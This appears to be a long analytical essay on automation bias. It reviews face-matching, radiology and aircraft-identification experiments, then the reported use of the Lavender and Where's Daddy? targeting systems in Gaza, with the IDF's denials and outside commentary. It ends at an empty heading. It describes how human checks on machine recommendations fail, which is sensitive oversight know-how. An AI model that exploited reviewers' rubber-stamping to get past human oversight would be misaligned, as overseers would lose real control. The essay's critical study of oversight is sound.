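Locating a man at home can put his family at risk. The Israeli tool known as Where's Daddy? reportedly alerted operators when a marked man entered a certain place, often his family's house. When an alert correctly places him at home, his family is probably there too.

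## Experiments on people who confirm a machine's match

Once software has identified a man and he has been located through a phone or an address, a person still has to approve the result. Psychologists have measured the catch rate, the share of errors that a person removes at this step, in laboratory experiments.

In most of these experiments, a volunteer sees photographs of two faces, often with a computer's assessment, and decides whether they show the same person. Comparing two faces is much simpler than judging a targeting file, but the volunteer, like the officer who reviews one, has to accept or reject an identification proposed by a machine.

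### Matching faces without a machine

Most people are not good at comparing strangers' faces, although they expect to be because they recognise their friends so easily. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested thirty officers at the Sydney passport office. Students came to their desks with ID cards, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph for each card showed the student in front of them. They accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

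The test was easier than the real job. An impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him, but the experimenters had to choose each false photograph from about 17 students of the same sex. The genuine photographs were also only a few days old.

Experience did not seem to improve accuracy. The officers had spent more than eight years in the job on average, and those with long service did no better than recent recruits. In a second test, which used pairs of photographs, the officers took longer than a group of students and were no more accurate overall. White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right, so they have little to learn from. Accuracy varied widely between officers, however. Some made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70%, where guessing would have given 50%.

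The same laboratory then tested a task closer to a military search. Australian passport staff use software that compares each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, to catch people applying under a second name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), the software searched more than a million photographs and listed the eight faces most like the applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to say which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. The applicant was present in half of the lists.

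Staff who used this software every day gave the right answer 48% of the time, the same rate as untrained students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail for a living, were right 69% of the time.

These scores are much lower than those from the officers' desks, partly because a program that searches a million faces finds the strangers who look most like the person sought, and those are the hardest for a human to reject. An officer reviewing the results of a search through a whole population would face the same difficulty, and a better search program would increase it.

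### What a displayed verdict does

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured it in 343 adults in Maryland, who judged twelve pairs of faces on paper with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

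When the two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs shown without a label. A wrong "same" label raised that to 25%, while the rate for pairs labelled "different" was 17%.

Howard and colleagues found that the label made volunteers readier to say "same" but barely changed their *d′*, or ability to tell true pairs from false ones. There was therefore little sign that people read the label and stopped looking at the faces. The label had the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people than computers. This suggests that an officer may defer to an analyst's conclusion as readily as to a program's.

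In a later experiment by the same group, the computer's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). People seem to rely more on the machine when its answer is harder to check.

The effect can be much larger than six percentage points. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments with 30 students each. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 showed different people. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong, and 20% were "unresolved".

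Students told to ignore the labels caught 61% of the mismatches labelled "same". A second group was told that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully. This group caught 48% of the mismatches labelled "same" and 69% of those labelled "unresolved". The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but the instruction to check carefully clearly did not stop the "same" labels from misleading the second group.

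In the third experiment, the students saw no wrong labels during the first two thirds of the session, and for the first third the program also showed them whether each answer was right. Wrong labels then appeared without warning. The share of mismatches the students caught was 39 percentage points lower when the label read "same" than when it read "different". Each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label in this last part, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

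The table turns these results into the strength of an approval, the factor by which it raises the odds that a match is right.

| Reviewers | Verdict shown | Catch rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | Strength of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport officers (White and colleagues) | None | 86% | 6% | 6.7 |
| Maryland volunteers (Howard and colleagues) | None | 81% | 30% | 3.7 |
| Maryland volunteers | "Same person" | 75% | 28% | 2.9 |
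| Students told to check (Fysh and Bindemann) | "Unresolved" | 69% | 26% | 2.4 |
| Students told to check | "Same" | 48% | 15% | 1.6 |

The three studies used faces of different difficulty, so only rows from the same study can be compared. In both studies that varied the verdict, an approval was weaker evidence of a match after people had seen the word "same", though the drop in the Maryland study was small enough to be due to chance. In the earlier example, 31% of the army's recommendations are wrong. If its reviewers performed like the students in the last row, about 22% of its approvals would still be wrong, compared with 6% if they performed like the passport officers.

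### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Students may defer to a computer because they lack expertise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who do have expertise. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

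When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 46%. Radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating were counted as wrong, so they may have rejected wrong suggestions somewhat more often than these percentages suggest.

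*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar pattern. Nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without an AI program's marks. For scans on which the program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks, but only 23% with them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced doctors and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

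Experience protected radiologists to some degree but did not help passport officers, perhaps because radiologists get more feedback. A radiologist can often learn from a biopsy or a later scan what the patient really had, while a passport officer hardly ever hears about an impostor who got through. Officers who approve strikes are probably more like passport officers in this respect, since the army may go on recording a person killed by mistake as a fighter.

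### When errors are rare

In most of these tests, the machine's recommendation was wrong in a large share of cases. A reviewer at work may see a wrong recommendation only occasionally, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 for people searching images for a target, and Papesh and Goldinger found it in face matching in 2014. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarises the face-matching study, in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

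This probably happens because reviewers learn, after a long run of true matches, that "same" is almost always the right answer, and need a more obvious difference before saying otherwise. Their total number of mistakes stays low, but they miss more of the mismatches, which may be the more harmful errors.

The effect offsets part of the benefit of better software. Suppose an army's program produces 10,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, and its officers miss a quarter of the errors, as in Papesh and Goldinger's study, so they approve 1,250 wrong recommendations. The army then improves the program until only a tenth are wrong, but the officers' miss rate rises to 50%, so they approve 500 wrong ones. The program makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get past the officers falls by only 60%.

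People who rely on machines seem to show the same pattern. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reports that participants made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment were in a similar position to those using the highly accurate system, because they had seen only correct labels for most of the session.

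*When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) compared security professionals with other people on an ID-matching task that included rare fakes and found no difference in ability. It attributes the professionals' errors partly to their limited awareness of how often they make them. This limited awareness is understandable, because when fakes are rare, a screener who accepts every document is right nearly every time.

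### Short deadlines and long sessions

Time pressure makes face matching less accurate, though by less than one might expect. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) gave 80 students 200 pairs of faces, only 15 of which were mismatches. An on-screen gauge showed whether the students were keeping to a target time, which ranged from two to ten seconds per pair. At two seconds, they caught 58% of the mismatches. In a second experiment, 60 students caught 54% at targets of both two and four seconds, about 11 percentage points lower than at eight seconds.

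The students took about three seconds on average when the target was eight. A rule giving reviewers at least a minute per case would therefore not guarantee that they spend the minute looking.

A long session lowered the catch rate more than a short deadline did. In the first experiment, the catch rate fell from 74% in the first 40 pairs to 53% in the last 40, while the share of true matches that the students accepted rose from 66% to 81%. The students had become much readier to say "same", though no worse at telling faces apart. The second experiment showed a smaller decline, from 63% to 54%, which could be chance. Earlier studies had found the same drift even when half of the pairs were mismatches, so the rarity of mismatches alone does not explain it. An officer working through a long list may therefore catch fewer errors at the end than at the beginning.

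In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants judged whether each pair matched, saw a face recognition system's verdict, and then answered again without seeing the faces. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time; it was wrong on six of the 78 pairs.

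The verdicts raised overall accuracy from 65% to 79% and helped most at two seconds. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, however, they lowered accuracy from about 44% to about 26%, as inferred from the published counts.

The 44% matters as much as the 26%. The experimenters had assigned the errors to pairs that were hard for a real face recognition program to classify, and people found the same pairs hard, since they were right on 65% of pairs overall. A reviewer who sees the same two photographs as the software will often be least accurate on the cases where the software is wrong. Experiments that place wrong labels at random, as those in Maryland and Kent did, don't reproduce this overlap and may overstate how many real errors people would catch.

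People did not clearly accept more of the system's errors when they had less time. Accuracy on pairs the system got wrong fell 44% from its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the differences could be chance. Confidence made a clearer difference. Participants who had been guessing changed their answer on a third of these pairs, while those who had been certain changed it on 7%.

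Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza, which is longer than any of the time limits in these experiments. That is enough time to compare two faces, but an officer cannot determine whether a man is a fighter, whether the phone is his or whether he is at home by studying a screen more closely.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a military task. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. The last five were harder because the pictures hid some of the features more completely.

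In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong whatever the description. Across the whole sample, people changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on AI followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and those who know more are less so.

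In May 2025 they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, because participants could see all the features needed to check the advice in those rounds. The public group switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

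Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public had an 18.2% chance of switching to the wrong answer and the cadets had an 8.3% chance, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. This is the best direct evidence that military trainees resist bad machine advice better than civilians of the same age.

The study's total of 1,592 rounds seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so these figures can't be read as catch rates of 82% and 92%. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the study's total. Someone who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and then got the same wrong answer from the AI, had no reason to switch but would count as having resisted the advice.

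The practice scores allow a rough correction. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and the cadets identified 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the public ended up rejecting about 34% of the AI's wrong identifications (52% minus 18%) and the cadets about 69% (77% minus 8%). Most of that gap would come from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft. They would also have given up a right answer less often, about 11% of the time compared with 35% for the public.

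The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Members of the public in the comparison group responded to neither the description nor the type of adviser. *What is Human in Judgment?* interprets the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so cadets gained nothing by relying on it. Outside the laboratory, such a description would usually be informative, but an officer who trusts a system because the army calls it well tested depends on the quality of the army's tests.

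Other differences between the groups may matter too. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited finished it. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that West Point's training explains the result but acknowledges that it cannot prove this.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also reject machine advice that they should have accepted, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise. Wrongly rejecting a machine's identification spares a legitimate target if the aircraft is a fighter, but can kill a planeload of passengers if it is an airliner.

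The West Point study reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures have the same problem as the others. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of the rounds that included it, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected nearly nine tenths of the correct advice. Many of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

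Face-matching studies give firmer evidence. Hua and colleagues' participants reached 79% accuracy with help from a system that was right 92.3% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Mueller and colleagues told 110 Londoners that their system had previously been more than 99.9% accurate, but none of them scored 100% with its help, even though it made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in the test.

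The same people therefore trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others, so making them more suspicious in general would not solve the problem.

### What researchers have tried

Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer, an obvious remedy, did not stop them from giving up correct answers in Hua and colleagues' study or in the aircraft experiments. None of these studies included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so they cannot show how much worse the usual order would have been. In Hua and colleagues' data, participants would have caught about 44% of the system's errors instead of 26% if they had kept their first answers, but they would have lost its help on the other 72 pairs.

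One way to keep both the person's judgement and the algorithm's is to record them separately, then combine them by a statistical rule without letting the person revise theirs. Fysh and Bindemann cite an early study in which such a combination matched faces almost perfectly, and Hua and colleagues cite others in which it did better than the person or the algorithm alone. The method works best when the two make different mistakes.

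Showing a score instead of a verdict has a smaller effect. Mueller and colleagues showed some participants only "match" or "mismatch" and others the system's similarity score for the two faces. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. People who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match", a shift visible within the first 40 pairs. Those who saw the score shifted less and relied less on the system when its result was uncertain. They were no better overall at telling matches from mismatches, and because the system never made a mistake, the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch one.

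Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 students verdicts from a real program that was right about 93% of the time. The students were told that the program was 95% accurate for one block of faces, 70% accurate for another, and of unknown accuracy for a third. In the study's statistical model, a typical student overruled 73% of the program's errors when told "95%", 79% when told "70%", and 80% when told the accuracy was unknown. Students' accuracy when the program was right hardly changed, at 94% or 95%. Leaving out a high accuracy figure may therefore help people catch more errors without making them less accurate on correct verdicts, though the students' total scores did not differ reliably between the three blocks.

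Training has had mixed results. Almost all of the Sydney passport officers had taken a course in comparing faces feature by feature, but they did no better than the general public on a standard test. Telling people after each case whether they were right has produced modest improvements. But in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, the students seem to have learned to follow the labels because they got feedback during a run of correct ones. Feedback probably needs to include cases where the machine is wrong.

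Choosing the right people may improve accuracy more than changing the display. The specialist examiners outscored ordinary passport staff by 21 percentage points, a larger difference than any change of display produced, and individual passport officers in that study ranged from 20% to 85% correct. Nobody knows how much of the examiners' lead came from talent and how much from training. Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs of people did no better than their better member, or were less accurate than two people making independent errors should have been.

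Two other proposals remain largely untested in face matching. White and colleagues, in their study of candidate lists, suggested adding cases with known answers to the daily work of passport staff. This would measure their catch rate under real conditions and might also counter the prevalence effect by making errors less rare, but the study did not test it. The other proposal is to hold reviewers accountable for their mistakes. Mueller and colleagues think that officials who know the harm a missed impostor can do may be less inclined to say "match" than volunteers with nothing at stake, and they recommend testing police and border staff to find out.

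A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, concludes that the most effective designs make people critically examine a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations alone can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### From the laboratory to a war

The volunteers in these experiments risked nothing by being wrong, and nobody died because of their answers. An officer has stronger reasons to be careful, but may also have commanders who want more targets, colleagues who approve quickly, and a fear of letting go an enemy who later kills someone. The experiments do not show which of these pressures would have more effect, so the 48% and 86% in the table above are not estimates of any army's catch rate.

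A wrong face match is a mistake about who someone is. None of these studies tested whether people can spot a wrong role, a borrowed phone or an outdated address, which are different kinds of error.

The largest difference is probably that most participants had the evidence they needed in front of them. Both faces were on the page, and in the easier aircraft rounds the wings and tail were visible. In the harder rounds, the pictures hid one of the three features completely. *What is Human in Judgment?* left those rounds out of its measure of automation bias because participants could not check whether the advice was right. An officer who sees only a name, a score and a map coordinate is in much the same position as participants in the excluded rounds.

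## Gaza: what intelligence officers said about Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Six Israeli intelligence officers have described approving targets in Gaza within seconds, based on little more than a name and a voice. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed them for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. He shared their accounts with The Guardian before publication. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm what they said.

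In The New Yorker's *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), Abraham explained that the army drafted all six officers after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. They served in the intelligence directorate and had used programs like Lavender themselves. Most spoke to Abraham because they objected to things the army had asked them to do, and they risked prison by talking. They are not a random sample of officers, and their units may have been worse than average. But not all of them were hostile to the system. The most senior, whom Abraham calls B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. also described his own part in unflattering terms, and people seldom invent details that make them look bad.

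Six people with direct experience can show that a practice existed where they worked and what their orders were, but not how common it was across the army or how many of its targets were wrong. Israeli law also required Abraham's editors to submit the article to the military censor, who can remove passages. Journalists may not reveal what the censor cut, so readers cannot tell whether anything is missing.

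### A score for almost everyone

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Officers first had to confirm that the man belonged to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and then find out where he lived, how he communicated and when he was at home. They could do this by hand because there were only a few dozen names. After October 7 the army extended the policy to every member of both military wings, including the lowest ranks, whom it had not routinely tracked.

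According to the officers, the army found these men with Lavender. The software drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people for its own 2024 investigation, reports that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

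Human Rights Watch examined a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and believes it describes either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The method trains software on a list of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unconfirmed. Without a list of confirmed civilians, the developers could not directly measure how often the software flagged civilians, but they could manually check a sample of the people it had flagged, as the officers say the army did.

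The list of known militants may have included civilians. One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training used data on civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on a rescue worker's calls will pick out other people who make similar calls, so a few loosely applied labels in the training data can lead to many wrong flags.

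Officers could also change the threshold. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores because their superiors kept shouting for more. Four of the six officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. B. also said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the software started marking police officers and civil defence workers.

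### The sample behind the 90%

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that the software had marked 90% of them correctly. The army had used Lavender only as an aid until then, but now approved its lists for general use. From then on, the officers said, nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

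The sample came from people Lavender had already marked, so the remaining 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 wrong names. An army needs to know this error rate before it relies on such a list, and random sampling is a sound way to estimate it, but the sample could not justify dropping the other checks.

Chance is the smallest difficulty. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% margin of error was:

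**1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 3.4 percentage points**

The true accuracy could then plausibly have been from 86.6% to 93.4%, so between about 2,400 and 5,000 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. A sample of 900 would have narrowed the margin of error to 2 percentage points.

It is less clear what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the 90% in one place as accuracy about a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another says the other 10% did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a municipal clerk might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

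The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 real militants. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Those estimates leave out Islamic Jihad, whose fighters could make up the difference. But Lavender would still have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza while wrongly marking only about 0.16% of everyone else. In one test, the NSA's courier software had a similar false-positive rate but found only half of the couriers. The pre-war estimates may have been too low. If they weren't, either the 90% applied to a shorter list or the staff counted some people outside the military wings as correct.

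The staff may well have drawn their sample from a shorter list, because the army kept changing the threshold. Suppose they drew it when Lavender had marked 20,000 people, and the army later lowered the threshold until it had marked 37,000. If 10% of the first 20,000 names and 30% of the 17,000 added names were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19%. The army would have needed a new sample after each change to measure the error rate, and none of the officers mentioned one.

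The result also depends on what evidence the staff used. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked a man because he had the same name and nickname as a militant, or because he was using a militant's old phone. A reviewer who looked him up in the same files Lavender used might find the militant's old calls under his number and record the match as correct. The mistake could have been found with a separate source, such as an informant who knew the man. Neither report explains which kind of evidence the staff had.

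Even a perfect sample of this kind would have measured only the first step, a person's affiliation. It would not have tested whether the army was following the right phone, whether the man was at home or who else was in the house. In the earlier worked example, 90% of the recommendations were right about the man's role, but only 69% were still right after the phone and location steps.

### From a name to a house

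The army's surveillance systems linked each marked person to a family home. Officers then entered the names into tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a person seemed to have come home. The officers said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that tracks people this way, but could not confirm any other technical details.

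At first, the officers said, these programs tracked several thousand people, including members of Hamas's special forces and everyone who had entered Israel on October 7. The army later added everyone Lavender had marked. One officer said he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

B. said that a militant might give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and that the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. He said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. The sample may have missed many of these cases. If the militant belonged to Hamas and the staff checked only his affiliation, they would have counted his name as correct even if his brother was carrying the phone. These errors would then be in addition to the 10%.

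An alert could also be out of date by the time the bomb fell. The full text of the investigation, which Green Social Thought also carries, describes a man officers believed was home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. Another officer said colleagues sometimes checked a target's location again, and sometimes went ahead without checking because he had been there within the last few hours. A man's presence at home at 8 p.m. is weak evidence that he will sleep there, particularly if he knows the army bombs houses at night.

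Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports a similar case from mid-November 2023, citing two people familiar with it. The air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Eight officers told Kingsley that gaps of several hours were common.

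### What a man's voice can rule out

The officers said that before a strike on a suspected junior militant, the only required check on the person was that the target was male. Neither armed group has women in its military wing, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said that telling a man's voice from a woman's takes little time. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval.

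The check could catch few of the errors that the officers described:

| Error | Would a voice check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The militant's wife now uses his phone | Yes |
| His brother or grown son now uses it | No |
| The man has the same name as a militant | No |
| He is a police officer or a rescue worker | No |
| He left Hamas before the war | No |
| He has gone out since the alert | No |
| Other families have moved into the house | No |

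Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 names are wrong, and that in 200 of those cases the officer hears a woman. The officer rejects those 200 and approves the other 800 along with the 9,000 correct names, so 8.2% of the approvals are wrong instead of 10%. Such an approval has a strength of 1.25, lower than the 1.6 for students who followed a computer's wrong "same" labels in the face-matching experiments. The invented figure of 200 may be too high, since The Guardian describes the 37,000 people on the list as men. The check could not catch an innocent man on the list, however long the officer listened, unless the officer also paid attention to what the man said.

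The experiments on automation bias are therefore only partly relevant here, because most of their participants could see evidence that the machine was wrong. An officer who follows a protocol of checking only the person's sex cannot catch the other errors, even if he has no bias. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so after finding that the system was usually right, much like the students who learned to follow the labels after a run of correct ones. But the army had also decided that the shorter check was enough.

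Officers also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, and could stop it if the number exceeded a limit. Two of the six officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks. This check did not test whether the target was a militant, and it had errors of its own. The software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five people, even if all ten were still there.

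Displaced families often crowded into the houses that were still standing. Kingsley describes a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. According to two brothers who survived, 52 people were there when it was hit on November 16, 2023, and the strike killed at least 42 of them. If nine tenths of the neighbourhood had left, the method would have estimated that only one or two people were in the house. The army said it had been aiming at a tunnel, so this was not a case of mistaken identity, but it shows how an undercount could lead to the approval of a strike that a limit was meant to prevent.

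### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims in a statement that the Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called some of the claims baseless and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. It denied using AI to identify militants or to estimate whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It said that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in IDF directives.

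In the same statement, the IDF said that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. It also said that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that it examines exceptional incidents thoroughly. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

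The IDF (2024) keeps to this position on a page of its website last updated in October 2026. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" whose data the army regularly updates and verifies. Under the procedures it describes, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. These procedures do not allow the army to target a person solely because he is in the database. The IDF says that such tools make analysts less likely to make errors.

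Much of the Israeli response concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what their units did. Both accounts could be true if some units ignored the rules. But the IDF told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender, while the six officers said that superiors had permitted it. Those two claims contradict each other. The Israeli replies don't include an error rate or a count of the names that analysts rejected, either of which would help settle the disagreement.

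The army's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the Unit 8200 officer described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score. But the 16 soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley described Israel's databases, including Lavender, as lists of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the army's description. Lavender could be a database that also holds scores. If so, whether officers treated a high score as proof matters more than what the system is called.

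### What other reporters and analysts found

Two newspapers later interviewed many more people than Abraham had and found that the amount of checking varied a great deal. Their sources are anonymous, so some may be the same people who spoke to Abraham.

The Washington Post reports that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times they had to confirm only that the target was male, which supports B.'s account. But vetting a target from Lavender or The Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings, could take from three minutes to five hours, and even three minutes is nine times as long as B. spent.

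Kingsley and other reporters for The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that verification varied between units. Three of them said that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. Elsewhere, officers confirmed someone only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's military wing. That check also starts from a voice on a phone, but it could reveal that the phone was borrowed or the name was shared, because what the speaker says is evidence about his role. Abraham's sources also described uneven checking, with some junior officers doing more than the male-only rule required because they thought it outrageous.

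Some soldiers could also check who was in a house. According to The Washington Post, they obtained photographs of people in their homes and used face recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. One soldier said the matches seemed accurate. Such a check could reveal that a militant's brother had his phone, but it could not show whether a matched man was still an active member of Hamas, and some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that.

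Commanders further up may not have known how weak the evidence was. A former senior official told the newspaper that intelligence reports treated every finding "as the same", whether it came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander reading such a report may believe that an analyst has already judged the finding, when he is the first person to question the software's answer. Six officers also told Kingsley that the databases sometimes contained outdated information, although the army says it keeps Lavender current.

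Outside analysts disagree about how much to infer from the officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, warns that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, and that procedures probably differed between commanders. It still concludes that people probably did not examine every target thoroughly, because the army struck so many. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* takes an opposing view, pointing out that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. But a signature is weak evidence of a review when each lawyer has so many to give. The first commentary suggests that legal advice may have consisted only of checking whether the predicted deaths were below the limit.

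David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National in *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that people should not jump to conclusions before outsiders had examined the system. He added that if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules people had set, not a malfunction. The officers' testimony largely supports his second point. By their account, the software performed about as well as the army expected, and the army chose to accept the errors. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that Lavender could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people.

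Little has come out since then about the system's inner workings. Sylvia (2025), a review of what outsiders know about Israel's military AI, still relies on the investigative reports to explain the roles of Lavender and The Gospel. It describes both as tools that help combine intelligence into target profiles.

### Strikes that nobody checked afterwards

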